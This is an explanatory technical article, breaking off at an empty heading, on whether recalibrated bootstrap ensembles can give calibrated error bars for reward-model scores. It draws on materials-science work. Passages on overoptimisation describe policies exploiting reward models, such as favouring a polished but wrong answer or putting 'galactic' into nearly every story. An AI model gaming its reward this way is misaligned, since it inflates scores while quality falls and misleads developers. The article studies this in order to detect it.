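# Calibrated bootstrap ensembles as a measure of reward-model uncertainty under optimisation

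## What are reward models, optimisation pressure and bootstrap ensembles?

A reward model is a model trained on human or AI judgements to give a response a numerical score. Developers of language models use one where no program can check an answer, because they cannot ask people to judge millions of responses. A bootstrap ensemble is a group of models, each trained on a different random resample of the same data. The differences between their predictions give a rough idea of how uncertain the group's prediction is. Engineers who search for new materials can turn those differences, using little computation, into error bars that contain the true value a known fraction of the time. An ordinary reward model gives a score with no error bar, and developers then train other systems to score as highly on it as they can. A similar method would be useful to them if it also worked for reward models.

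According to *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), developers now use reinforcement learning against a learned reward model mainly for open-ended conversation, and rule-based checkers for subjects such as mathematics. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping numerical reward models and having the language model itself judge responses against written criteria.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

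Suppose a reward model scores four responses to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". Response A is correct and uses an everyday comparison, and it scores 2.0. Response B is correct but reads like a textbook, and it scores 1.0. Response C wrongly claims that the sky reflects the sea, and it scores −0.5. Response D makes the same mistake as C but opens by praising the question and uses neat headings, and it scores 3.0.

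People find it hard to hand out such numbers consistently, and easier to say which of two responses they like better. Training data for reward models therefore usually consist of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model links the comparisons to scores. If r(A) is the score of response A, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between A and B is 1.0, so the model predicts that 73% of judges will choose A. The difference between A and C is 2.5, so it predicts 92% will choose A over C.

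Fitting uses the formula to infer scores from recorded comparisons. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected response has the higher score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer, which predicted words, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that each comparison influences the model in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is r(chosen) − r(rejected). This weight is about 0.02 for a pair that the model already separates correctly by 4 points and 0.5 for a pair with equal scores.

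The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a response that scores higher on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores lower on another. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon trained a language model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one public reward model over several sets of human comparisons. The responses that people had rejected averaged 12.08 in one set, while the responses that people had chosen averaged −4.23 in another. *Rufus-Air* warns against ranking the sets by these averages, because the scores share no common zero.

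### Selecting and training for a high score

The policy is the model whose outputs a developer wants to improve, which here is the language model that writes the responses. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the developer selects outputs, or trains the policy, for high reward. Developers apply it in two standard ways.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Suppose the policy writes response D only once in 200 attempts, and D scores higher than any other response. D is then selected about 2% of the time with n = 4 and more than 99% of the time with n = 1,000. A larger n makes rare, high-scoring responses more likely to be selected, whatever the reason for their high scores.

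Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, and the training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(optimised policy ‖ starting policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses sampled from the optimised policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under that policy than under the starting one. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight β sets how strongly divergence from the starting policy is penalised. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the known exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here too, adding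 a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because the rescaling cancels it.

The table applies this solution to the four responses, using made-up starting probabilities and made-up "true quality" scores out of ten, like those a panel of teachers might give.

| Response | Reward score | True quality | Starting policy | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, clear | 2.0 | 9 | 20% | 47% | 41% |
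| B: correct, dense | 1.0 | 6 | 50% | 44% | 2% |
| C: wrong | −0.5 | 2 | 29.5% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| D: wrong, polished | 3.0 | 3 | 0.5% | 3% | 57% |
| Average score | | | 0.77 | 1.45 | 2.55 |
| Average quality | | | 5.4 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| KL from start (nats) | | | 0 | 0.32 | 2.92 |

A mild push moves probability from the wrong answer C to the good answer A, which raises both average score and average quality. Under a stronger push, the average score keeps rising, but most of the further gain comes from D, which the reward model overrates, and average quality falls almost to its starting level.

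In this second stage, called overoptimisation, the reward-model score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used it for optimising so hard against a learned model that the true objective suffers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it more narrowly, requiring true reward to fall. The wider definition is more useful here because a developer who trusts a rising score is already misled when quality stalls.

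The effect is easy to see in current systems. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write short stories against a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward model's score rose throughout training, while the score on an external writing benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reader might enjoy one such story, but the reward model scores each story separately, so the score did not penalise repetition across stories.

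KL divergence is the usual measure of optimisation pressure. For best-of-n, many papers compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the sky example, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence levels off near log 200, about 5.3 nats, because it cannot increase once D wins every time. The formula is a good approximation when the policy rarely writes the same response twice in n draws, as is common for long texts. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal divergence does not mean equal pressure unless the method is also the same.

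### Bootstrap resampling, bagging and out-of-bag data

A bootstrap resample is a set of examples drawn at random from the training data, with each example put back before the next draw, until the set is as large as the original. If the training data are five comparisons numbered 1 to 5, a resample might be 2, 5, 2, 1, 4, which counts comparison 2 twice and omits comparison 3. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", trains one model on each of many resamples and averages the models' predictions. The standard deviation of the models' predictions for one input is the ensemble spread.

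With N examples, the chance that a resample misses a given one is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e as N grows, so each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples. In an ensemble of 64 members, about 23 or 24 are trained without a given example, and the average of their predictions for it is called the out-of-bag prediction. Comparing out-of-bag predictions with the known answers shows how wrong the ensemble tends to be on fresh data, without the developer having to set any data aside.

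The raw spread of an ensemble's predictions is a poor error bar. Palmer, Du and colleagues (2021) tested it on materials science data in *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*. Larger spread went with larger errors, but the spread overstated the error for random forests, which are bagged ensembles of decision trees, and understated it for an ensemble of Gaussian process models, which fit smooth functions to the data. To correct the scale, Folie and Hutchinson (2022), in *Multivariate Prediction Intervals for Random Forests*, multiply the spread by a recalibration factor α, which they compute from the out-of-bag errors.

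Ensembles are also the most common way to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods. Most of these are not strictly bootstrap ensembles, because their members start from different random settings but train on the same comparisons. No member therefore has out-of-bag examples, which would provide an easy check on fresh data.

### What an error bar can mean

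Two judges who read A and B may disagree, and the same judge may answer differently on another day. If the true gap between the scores is 1.0, about 27% of judgements will favour B, however accurately the reward model estimates that gap. More data do not remove this disagreement, which is called label noise, but they do reduce uncertainty about how common it is. If seven of ten independent comparisons favour A, a standard 95% interval for the share of judgements that favour A runs from about 40% to 89%. If 731 of a thousand do, it runs from 70% to 76%.

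A predicted preference near 50% can mean that people are split, or that the model has seen too little data to tell. The score gap alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Disagreement between ensemble members is meant to detect the second, because members trained on different resamples should differ most where the prediction depends on a few examples.

Confidence intervals and prediction intervals differ in a similar way. An engineer who has tested a thousand samples of an alloy knows its average strength very closely, but the next sample will still be above or below that average. A confidence interval is a range for the average, and its width shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value for a new input, so it must also allow for the scatter of individual values. Folie and Hutchinson complain that many studies have used confidence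 intervals as if they were prediction intervals. The methods in those studies estimate how much a prediction would change if the model were retrained on fresh data, which can be much smaller than the actual error.

Reward models are harder because nobody can measure a response's true score the way the engineer can measure the strength of the next sample. Judges only choose between pairs of responses, so Aouad and colleagues treat the true reward as unobserved. Anyone who wants prediction intervals for reward scores must first define what the intervals are supposed to contain.

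"Calibrated" has two meanings as well. Predicted preference probabilities are calibrated if, among the pairs where the model predicts 70%, people choose the favoured response about 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure this by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequency. Intervals are calibrated if their coverage, the share of cases in which they contain the true value, matches the stated level. A reward model can have well-calibrated probabilities without providing any intervals.

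Coverage is normally an average over inputs, so it can hide poor results on some of them. For example, intervals with a stated coverage of 90% might be tested on 900 factual questions and 100 requests for stories. If they contain the true value for 95% of the questions and 45% of the stories, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but the intervals are nearly useless for stories. A user with one particular story needs coverage at that input, which is much harder to guarantee. Folie and Hutchinson raise this objection to an earlier method that builds its intervals from pooled out-of-bag errors, regardless of the input. Someone choosing experiments needs narrow intervals close to past measurements and wide ones far from them. Ensemble spread at least varies from input to input, which is the main reason to start from it.

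### Choosing experiments one after another

The calibrated bootstrap developed in work where researchers use a model's predictions to decide what to measure next. In this process, called sequential design of experiments or sequential learning, an engineer fits a model to the materials measured so far and uses it to predict the properties of many untested candidates, with an interval for each prediction. The engineer then makes and measures a promising candidate, adds the result to the data and fits the model again. Researchers have used this process to search for battery materials, organic LEDs and solar-cell compounds.

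Intervals matter in this loop because the target usually lies beyond anything in the data. Many models cannot predict values far outside the range of their training examples, so their central prediction for a record-breaking material will almost never be record-breaking. A candidate with a moderate prediction and a wide interval may still have a fair chance of reaching the target, and the engineer can estimate that chance if the intervals are well calibrated.

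Best-of-n and reinforcement learning resemble the choosing step, in that a learned model ranks the options and the highest-ranked are favoured, but they often lack the measuring step. If the engineer picks a material because the model overrated it, a laboratory test reveals the error within the week, and the result becomes a training example that corrects the next fit. In the usual arrangement, as Yin and colleagues describe it, developers train the reward model once on a large set of human preferences and then use it to score every response during reinforcement learning. If the policy discovers response D, no teacher reads it, and the reward model keeps scoring it 3.0.

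Disagreement within an ensemble might still reveal that a score is unreliable. Suppose five members, with their scores shifted to a common zero, give D 5.1, 1.2, 3.9, 0.8 and 4.0. The average is 3.0, but the standard deviation is 1.9, so a cautious developer would check the score. Now suppose all five scores fall between 2.8 and 3.2 because every resample contained comparisons in which judges rewarded neat headings. The spread is then small and the interval narrow, even though D's score is as wrong as before.

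Recalibration may not repair the second case, because the factor α comes from ordinary training examples, where D is rare. Folie and Hutchinson's justification of their method assumes that the training data and the new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Palmer and colleagues warn that when new inputs differ substantially from the training data, even the calibrated spread will probably understate the error, "perhaps severely". Optimisation selects for such inputs, especially those that the model overrates. An interval calibrated on ordinary data may therefore be uninformative about outputs chosen because they score well.

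## How does the recalibrated bootstrap produce joint prediction intervals?

Even for ordinary inputs, ensemble spread reflects only part of a model's error. Imagine that an engineer could collect many training sets of the same size, fit a model to each, and compare every model's prediction for one alloy with a new measurement of it. The average squared error would split into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise variance.

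Bias is the gap between the true value and the models' average prediction. Variance measures how far the predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the scatter of the measurement itself, which no model can predict. In practice the engineer has only one training set, and bootstrap resampling imitates the missing ones. Palmer and colleagues point out that, without noise, the spread of a bootstrap ensemble estimates the variance, but imperfectly, because every resample reuses the same examples. If all the members fit straight lines to a curved relationship, they make nearly the same errors in the same places, so the spread there stays small.

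Palmer and colleagues measured how inaccurate the spread was by dividing each test error by the ensemble spread for the same input. If the spread were a correct error bar, these ratios would have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation was 0.71 for random forests that predicted how easily impurity atoms move through metals, so the spread was about 40% too large. It was 2.34 for random forests that predicted thermal conductivity, so the spread was less than half the right size. No fixed correction would have suited both data sets, even though both models were random forests.

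The same problem occurs in other fields. *Uncertainty calibration in molecular machine learning* (2026) tested ensembles of neural networks on two collections of molecular data and found that the raw uncertainties were systematically wrong. Simple corrections fixed them without retraining. In weather forecasting, *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* reports that forecasts did worse when they based their uncertainty on raw ensemble spread than when they based it on the size of past errors. At short range, the spread-based forecasts did worse even than climatology, which predicts what is usual for the time of year.

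### A straight-line correction

Palmer and colleagues correct the spread with a straight line:

calibrated spread = m × spread + c.

To choose m and c they need errors on examples that the ensemble did not train on, and they get them by cross-validation. They divide the training data into five parts, train an ensemble on four, predict the fifth, and continue until every part has had its turn. They do this for four different divisions, which means training 20 ensembles. They then treat each error as a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose standard deviation s is the calibrated spread, and pick the m and c that make the observed errors most likely. In practice they minimise the sum, over all examples, of

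ln(s²) + (error / s)².

The first term penalises wide error bars, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the stated s.

They tested this on ten data sets, one synthetic and nine from materials science, using held-out test data. The table gives the results for the impurity data, the only set on which they tried all four kinds of ensemble.

| Ensemble | Members | Error ÷ spread (standard deviation), before | After | Slope after |
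|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 500 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Gaussian processes | 200 | 2.18 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Ridge regression | 500 | 1.57 | 1.06 | 0.60 |
| Neural networks | 25 | 2.31 | 1.04 | 0.79 |

For the last column, they grouped the test predictions by calibrated spread and computed the typical (root-mean-square) error in each group. A line through the groups should have a slope of 1, so that inputs with twice the spread have twice the error.

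Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, shows why this column matters. After calibration, its error bars were nearly the right size overall, but the slope was only 0.597. In units of the training data's standard deviation, the fitted line pairs a calibrated spread of 0.3 with a typical error of 0.37, and a spread of 0.8 with an error of 0.67. The error bars are therefore too short where the ensemble members agree and too long where they disagree. Palmer and colleagues had expected a weak result, because most of a linear model's error usually comes from bias, which resampling does not reveal. Calibration can still scale all the error bars until they are right on average, so checking only the average would miss the problem.

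The neural networks are the most similar to reward models, but the evidence on them is limited. Each had a single hidden layer of ten units, and Palmer and colleagues thought 25 members were probably too few to give a stable estimate of m and c. They called for further study of ensembles whose members differ only in their random starting weights, as in most reward-model ensembles.

They also compared the ensemble with the built-in error bar of a single Gaussian process. On the impurity data, the built-in error bar was almost unrelated to the actual errors, with a slope of 0.28 after calibration, compared with 0.91 for the ensemble. On data about the stability of perovskite crystals, its slope was 0.76, so it does not always fail.

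The offset c matters most when the data are noisy. Palmer and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to their synthetic data and refitted the line for a random forest. Without noise, m was 0.45 and c was 0.07. With noise half as large as the variation in the original data, m fell to 0.17 and c rose to 0.41. With noise twice as large as that variation, m was about zero and c was 0.98, so every input received nearly the same error bar. This is correct when noise far outweighs every other source of error. They found the results unclear at intermediate noise levels.

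The journal version, *Calibration after bootstrap for accurate uncertainty quantification in regression models* (Palmer, Du and colleagues, 2022), keeps the central finding that the raw bootstrap spread is inaccurate and that a simple calibration greatly improves it.

### Calibrating with out-of-bag errors

Folie and Hutchinson simplify the correction to a single factor, α, and replace cross-validation with out-of-bag predictions. Their procedure for one output has five steps.

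1. For each training example, take the members whose resamples left it out, and compute the mean and standard deviation of their predictions.
2. Divide the absolute difference between that mean and the measured value by that standard deviation. The result is the standardised residual.
3. Choose a confidence level p, and find the value that a share p of the standardised residuals do not exceed.
4. Divide this value by η(p), the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that contain a share p of a normal distribution. The result is α. In symbols η(p) = Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 1.00 for p = 0.683 and 1.96 for p = 0.95.
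5. For a new input, compute the mean and the spread of all members' predictions. The prediction interval comes from a normal distribution with that mean and with standard deviation α × spread.

Suppose one training alloy has a measured strength of 10.0, and the ensemble members not trained on it predict 9.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised residual is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Suppose the standardised residuals for ten training alloys, including this one, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.6 and 6.0. Seven of the ten are no larger than 1.5, which is close to the target proportion p = 0.683, so the factor α is 1.5. If the ensemble then predicts 12.0 for a new alloy with a standard deviation of 0.4, the calibrated standard deviation is 0.6, and the 95% interval runs from about 10.8 to 13.2.

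Folie and Hutchinson use a percentile instead of maximum likelihood because it is less sensitive to a few extreme residuals. Without an offset, the likelihood method of Palmer and colleagues reduces to taking the root mean square of the standardised residuals. For the same ten numbers, this is 2.27, and most of that comes from the single value 6.0. If the worst alloy had given 3.0 instead, the likelihood factor would drop to 1.57, but α would still be 1.5. Folie and Hutchinson also found on synthetic data that a few large errors pushed the likelihood factor above theirs.

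Out-of-bag predictions also save computation, because the engineer has already trained every model that the calibration needs. However, the ensemble needs a reasonable number of members. With five members, about 39% of training examples would have fewer than two out-of-bag predictions, so step 1 could not compute a standard deviation for them.

Without the offset, a single factor has to correct both the average spread and how much the spread varies. Suppose raw spreads range from 1 to 3 and true uncertainty ranges from 3 to 5. A factor of 2 corrects the average but stretches the range to between 2 and 6, while a factor of 1 with an offset of 2 corrects both. In the weather study, the factor needed to correct the average exaggerated the differences between days so much that forecasts using the scaled spread were still worse than forecasts that didn't use the spread at all.

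Multiplying still has an advantage over the more common practice of widening all intervals by the same amount. *PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a close relative of the recalibrated bootstrap. It discards models that predict poorly, trains the rest on 1,000 resamples, and takes a range that covers most of the members' predictions. It then stretches every range by the same factor until 90% of the training values fall inside their out-of-bag ranges. On 17 data sets, the intervals reached 90% coverage and were over 20% narrower on average than those of leading conformal methods, which set widths from errors on held-out examples. On Miami house sales grouped by floor area, the intervals kept their coverage for both smaller and larger houses, while those of a standard conformal method that widens every interval equally did not. In further tests, replacing the factor with a constant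 addition worsened coverage of subgroups.

### Other intervals from the same ensemble

An engineer who has already trained a bagged ensemble could also compute jackknife error bars from it. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (Wager, Hastie and Efron, 2013) developed these to estimate the standard error of a bagged prediction. One version compares the average prediction of all members with the average of those trained without a given example, squares the difference, and sums the results over all training examples. The total measures how sensitive the prediction is to the particular training set. The calculation never compares a prediction with a measured value, so it can miss bias and measurement noise entirely.

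Folie and Hutchinson tested what happens when someone uses the jackknife as a prediction interval anyway. They trained random forests on 64 points from each of two simple functions, a stepped plateau and a cubic curve, and averaged the results over 250 repetitions. The jackknife estimate was often far below the true error, especially where the forest was biased, such as near a sudden step.

Another option is to pool all the out-of-bag errors and give every prediction an interval of the same width. On a synthetic problem with uniform noise, Folie and Hutchinson found these constant-width intervals as well calibrated as their own. This is unsurprising, since both methods use the same out-of-bag errors and a constant width suits constant noise. When some inputs are harder to predict than others, only the recalibrated bootstrap gives the harder ones wider intervals.

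In *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, Kim, Xu and Barber (2020) construct prediction intervals from out-of-bag predictions and out-of-bag errors. They prove a lower bound on coverage that holds for any data distribution, a guarantee the recalibrated bootstrap lacks. But their intervals do not adapt to the input, and Folie and Hutchinson know of no clear way to extend methods of this kind to several outputs without far more data.

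### From one output to several

An engineer often needs a material that meets several targets at once, and the errors in its predicted properties may be related. If the ensemble underestimates an alloy's stiffness, it may well underestimate its strength too. In a thesis on calibrated regression with neural networks, Dheur describes predicting several outputs as less explored than predicting one. Folie and Hutchinson found no earlier method for estimating how the errors are related in bagged ensembles.

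Their extension requires each member to predict all the outputs together. The engineer computes a separate recalibration factor for each output with the five steps above. Let t_bj be the prediction of member b for output j, let t̄_j be the average over all B members, and let α_j be the factor for output j. The estimated covariance between the errors in outputs j and k is

Cov_jk = (1 / (B − 1)) × Σ_b [α_j (t_bj − t̄_j)] × [α_k (t_bk − t̄_k)].

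Each bracket measures how far one member deviates from the average, after rescaling. If members that predict unusually high stiffness also tend to predict unusually high strength, the products are mostly positive, and so is the covariance. An equivalent form is

Cov_jk = ρ_jk × σ_j × σ_k,

where σ_j is the calibrated standard deviation for output j and ρ_jk is the correlation between the members' predictions for the two outputs. The joint prediction is then a multivariate normal distribution with these covariances, centred on the average predictions.

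Suppose the members' predictions for a new alloy have a spread of 0.4 for stiffness and 0.3 for strength, with a correlation of 0.6. The recalibration factors are 1.5 for stiffness and 2.0 for strength.

- Calibrated standard deviation for stiffness: 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6
- Calibrated standard deviation for strength: 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6
- Covariance: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

The covariance changes which combinations of errors are plausible. If the ensemble is 0.6 too low on both properties, the error lies inside the joint region that should contain 68.3% of cases, but if it is 0.6 too low on one and 0.6 too high on the other, the error lies well outside. With a correlation of zero, both errors would lie inside.

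The chance of meeting two targets depends even more strongly on the correlation. If each target lies 0.6, or one calibrated standard deviation, above the predicted value, the alloy has a 16% chance of reaching each target individually. Its chance of reaching both is 2.5% if the errors are unrelated, 7.3% with the correlation of 0.6, and 0.2% with a correlation of −0.6. An engineer who ignores correlations will overrate materials whose properties trade off against each other and underrate those whose properties rise together.

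The factors α_j correct the size of the predicted errors but leave ρ_jk unchanged. The method uses the correlation between members' predictions to estimate the correlation between the ensemble's errors, and no step compares the two. Out-of-bag data could be used to compare them, since they include the errors in all outputs for the same example. The only evidence for the correlations comes from tests of the finished intervals.

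### The confidence level and the tails

If the standardised residuals followed a normal distribution exactly, every choice of p would give the same recalibration factor α. Folie and Hutchinson checked this on a synthetic function with added noise, using 128 training points, 64 trees and 100 repetitions. The residuals were close to normal but had slightly fatter tails, so large errors were more common than under a normal distribution. The recalibration factor was roughly constant for moderate values of p and rose near p = 0.9.

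They use p = 0.683, which corresponds to one standard deviation, so their 95% intervals are somewhat too narrow whenever the tails are fat. Suppose the residuals follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. Choosing p = 0.683 gives α = 1.11, and the supposed 95% interval contains about 92% of values. Choosing p = 0.95 gives α = 1.31, which corrects the 95% interval but makes the 68.3% interval too wide. A normal distribution cannot match both levels, so p should be close to the level the user cares about.

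Residuals on real data were skewed and more sharply peaked than those on the synthetic functions. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) reports that heavy tails also make calibration harder to verify, because common calibration statistics become unreliable. For instance, an average of squared ratios may depend on whether the test set happens to include one or two extreme cases.

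### How well calibrated are the joint intervals?

Folie and Hutchinson tested the joint intervals on two synthetic functions and two real data sets. One real data set covers 688 thermoelectric materials, which convert waste heat into electricity, and the other covers the stiffness and stretch of 287 alloys. They counted how often the measured values fell inside the joint region that should contain about 68% of them. They also computed the probability density that each forecast assigned to the measured values, which is higher when a forecast is both narrow and accurate.

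They compared four ways of setting the correlations. The simplest sets them all to zero. Another uses the correlation between outputs in the training data, which is the same for every input. The other two compute a separate correlation for each input, one from jackknife covariances and the other from the members' predictions, as in the formula above. Using the members' predictions gave the best intervals overall.

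Folie and Hutchinson describe these intervals as consistently well calibrated across the four problems. The procedure does not guarantee this, because it fits each α to the errors in one output and never adjusts the coverage of the joint region.

The number of trees had little effect on how the four methods compared. Another test raised the noise in a synthetic function until it dominated. The calibrated standard deviation should then equal that of the noise, and it settled at 1.1 times that value. The method came this close without an offset because fully grown trees copy individual noisy measurements, so the noise appears in their disagreement. Smoother models average over many measurements, so their disagreement would reflect less of the noise.

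In all these tests, the new cases came from the same source as the training data, and both research groups report worse calibration when the sources differ.

### Choosing experiments with joint intervals

Good calibration helps an engineer only if it leads to better choices, so Folie and Hutchinson simulated the sequential search for a new material. In each round, the program draws 10,000 samples from the joint distribution for every untested candidate and counts how many meet all the targets. It then simulates measuring the candidate with the highest count by looking up its true values, and refits the random forest. The search ends when a candidate meets every target.

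One problem used 128 synthetic candidates with two outputs, and only two candidates met both targets. The outputs rose together in one region and traded off in another. The second problem used the thermoelectric data with four targets, which only one material satisfied. The searches began with 16 random measurements on the first problem and 32 on the second, and the researchers ran 64 trials of each method. The table shows the number of rounds needed.

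| How the correlations are set | Synthetic: mean | Synthetic: 95th percentile | Thermoelectric: mean | Thermoelectric: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 36.0 | 61 | 330 | 630 |
| From training data | 41.8 | 72 | 230 | 533 |
| Jackknife | 11.2 | 38 | 240 | 568 |
| Recalibrated bootstrap | 7.5 | 23 | 170 | 497 |
| Random choice of candidate | 36 | 87 | 328 | 623 |

On average, a search that ignored the correlations did no better than picking candidates at random. It chose materials that looked likely to meet each target separately but were very unlikely to meet them all. The same forest found a solution in 7.5 rounds once the correlations were included, so its predictions were useful. On the synthetic problem, using a single correlation from the training data also did badly, because the true relationship changed from one region to the other. Folie and Hutchinson designed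 the problem that way, so it favours methods whose correlations vary with the input.

The thermoelectric test is fairer but less decisive. The bootstrap needed 170 rounds on average and the training-data correlation needed 230, with standard errors of about 20 each, so the gap is roughly twice its standard error. In one trial out of twenty, the bootstrap needed nearly 500 rounds or more. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only a few data sets.

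The comparison mainly tests the correlations, because they are what differs between the first four rows. It is a weak test of α. When Folie and Hutchinson repeated the synthetic search with p = 0.95, which generally gives a larger α and wider intervals, the bootstrap again took 7.5 rounds. The search uses the intervals only to rank candidates, and widening them all together often barely changes the ranking. α matters far more to someone who needs the actual probability that a prediction is wrong, and they must rely on the calibration tests instead.

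The journal version, *Multivariate prediction intervals for bagged models* (Folie and Hutchinson, 2023), presents the method for bagged models in general, with random forests as one example. The formulas apply to any bagged ensemble whose members predict all the outputs. But the experiments in the 2022 version used only random forests, and Palmer and colleagues' results for ridge regression show how much the type of model can matter.

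### Does the spread follow the error?

A single factor works only if spread and error rise and fall together across inputs. In an appendix, Folie and Hutchinson argue that the spread of a random forest responds to all three parts of the error, but they concede that their arguments "are not precise".

Their argument about noise relies on fully grown trees reproducing individual measurements. When two trees reproduce different measurements near the same input, their predictions differ by an amount that depends on the noise.

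The spread among trees can follow their bias at the edge of the data. Suppose a quantity rises with slope 3 from zero at the left edge of the range from 0 to 1, and the training set has 99 points scattered uniformly at random. The point nearest the left edge is on average 0.01 away from it, so a tree that uses this point to predict the value at the edge is off by about 0.03. About 37% of the trees are trained without that point, and most of these use the next one, which doubles their error to about 0.06. A steeper slope increases both the bias and the disagreement among trees. The spread follows the bias here because resampling removes the point that limits the error. When a straight line fits a curve badly, removing a few points changes little, so the ensemble members still make similar errors.

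Their argument about variance has a larger gap. They hold the training set fixed and treat the members as independent random draws. The average of B independent draws has 1/B times the variance of one draw, so they conclude that the variance of the ensemble's prediction is proportional to the squared spread. But with the training set fixed, this calculation captures only the variance from the random choice of resamples, which shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows. The error from having one limited training set does not shrink, because all the members share that set.

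The relationship can be written out with the sharing included. Let v be the variance of one member's prediction across all possible training sets and resamples, and let κ be the correlation between two members trained on resamples of the same set. Then

- expected squared spread = (1 − κ) × v
- variance of the ensemble's average = κ × v + (1 − κ) × v / B.

The term κ × v and the squared bias are the shared error. All the members make this error, so it does not appear in their disagreement and averaging does not remove it. The remaining error is specific to each member, so it appears as disagreement and averaging reduces it as B grows.

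With 64 members and no bias or noise, the recalibration factor would need to be about 0.5 for κ = 0.2 and about 2 for κ = 0.8. For a bootstrapped simple average, κ is about 0.5 and the required factor is close to 1, which is why the bootstrap works so well for basic statistics. Trees that copy individual measurements tend to differ a lot from one another, which lowers κ and may explain why the raw spread was too large for several of the forests.

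Recalibration can therefore make up for shared error as long as the ratio of shared to member-specific error is similar across inputs. The tests on random forests suggest the ratio is often similar enough for new cases that resemble the training data. If one input has κ = 0.2 and another has 0.8, no single α can be right for both. An α fitted mostly to inputs of the first kind would make the error bars for the second kind about four times too short.

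## How can the method be applied to a model trained on comparisons?

The recalibrated bootstrap works for any model that predicts numbers, provided the training data contain the true numbers. Most reward models are instead trained on choices between responses. The table shows how to adapt Folie and Hutchinson's procedure to such data.

| Step for alloys | Equivalent for a reward model | Does it carry over? |
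|---|---|---|
| Resample the measured alloys | Resample the comparisons | Yes, if the comparisons are independent |
| Train one member on each resample | The same | Yes, at much greater cost |
| Find the out-of-bag mean and spread for each alloy | Find the out-of-bag mean and spread of the score gap for each comparison | Yes, with enough members |
| Divide the error by the spread | Divide the error in the gap by its spread | No, because nobody has measured the true gap |
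| Choose α from these ratios | The same | Yes, once the ratios exist |
| Give a new alloy an interval | Give a new pair of responses an interval for their gap | Yes |

Folie and Hutchinson did not study reward models. The middle column and the calculations below without a named source apply their formulas to comparisons and do not come from published experiments.

### Choices instead of measurements

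Suppose the out-of-bag members predict that response A beats response B by 1.0, with a spread of 0.4, and the judge chose A. The true gap might be 0.5, 1.0 or 5.0, since most judges would choose A in all three cases. The error in the predicted gap is therefore unknown.

Comparing probabilities instead does not help. The choice of A counts as 1 and the prediction was 0.73, so the error is 0.27. A spread of 0.4 in the gap corresponds to about 0.08 in probability, so the ratio of error to spread is 3.4. If the judge had chosen B, the ratio would have been 9.3. Both ratios would be just as large even if the prediction were exactly right, because they come from disagreement between judges. More data would make the ensemble members agree more closely, which would increase the ratios, so the most accurate ensembles would receive the largest factors α.

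*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) measured disagreement by the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, because comparisons have only two outcomes. This hides disagreement about large score gaps. Members that predict gaps of 5 and 8 differ by 3 points, but their probabilities differ by less than one percentage point.

Calibrating on the choices themselves gives a guarantee about the judge's answer, not about the reward gap. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) describes sets of possible answers that contain the judge's actual answer at least a stated share of the time. The method scores how badly the judge's answer to each held-out comparison fits the model. With 99 held-out comparisons and a permitted miss rate δ of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, and the set for a new comparison contains every answer that scores no higher. The guarantee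 holds if the new comparison comes from the same source as the held-out ones. But if 27% of judges prefer B to A, a set that contains the judge's answer 90% of the time for that pair must include both answers, however accurately the model estimates the reward gap.

### Substitutes for the true gap

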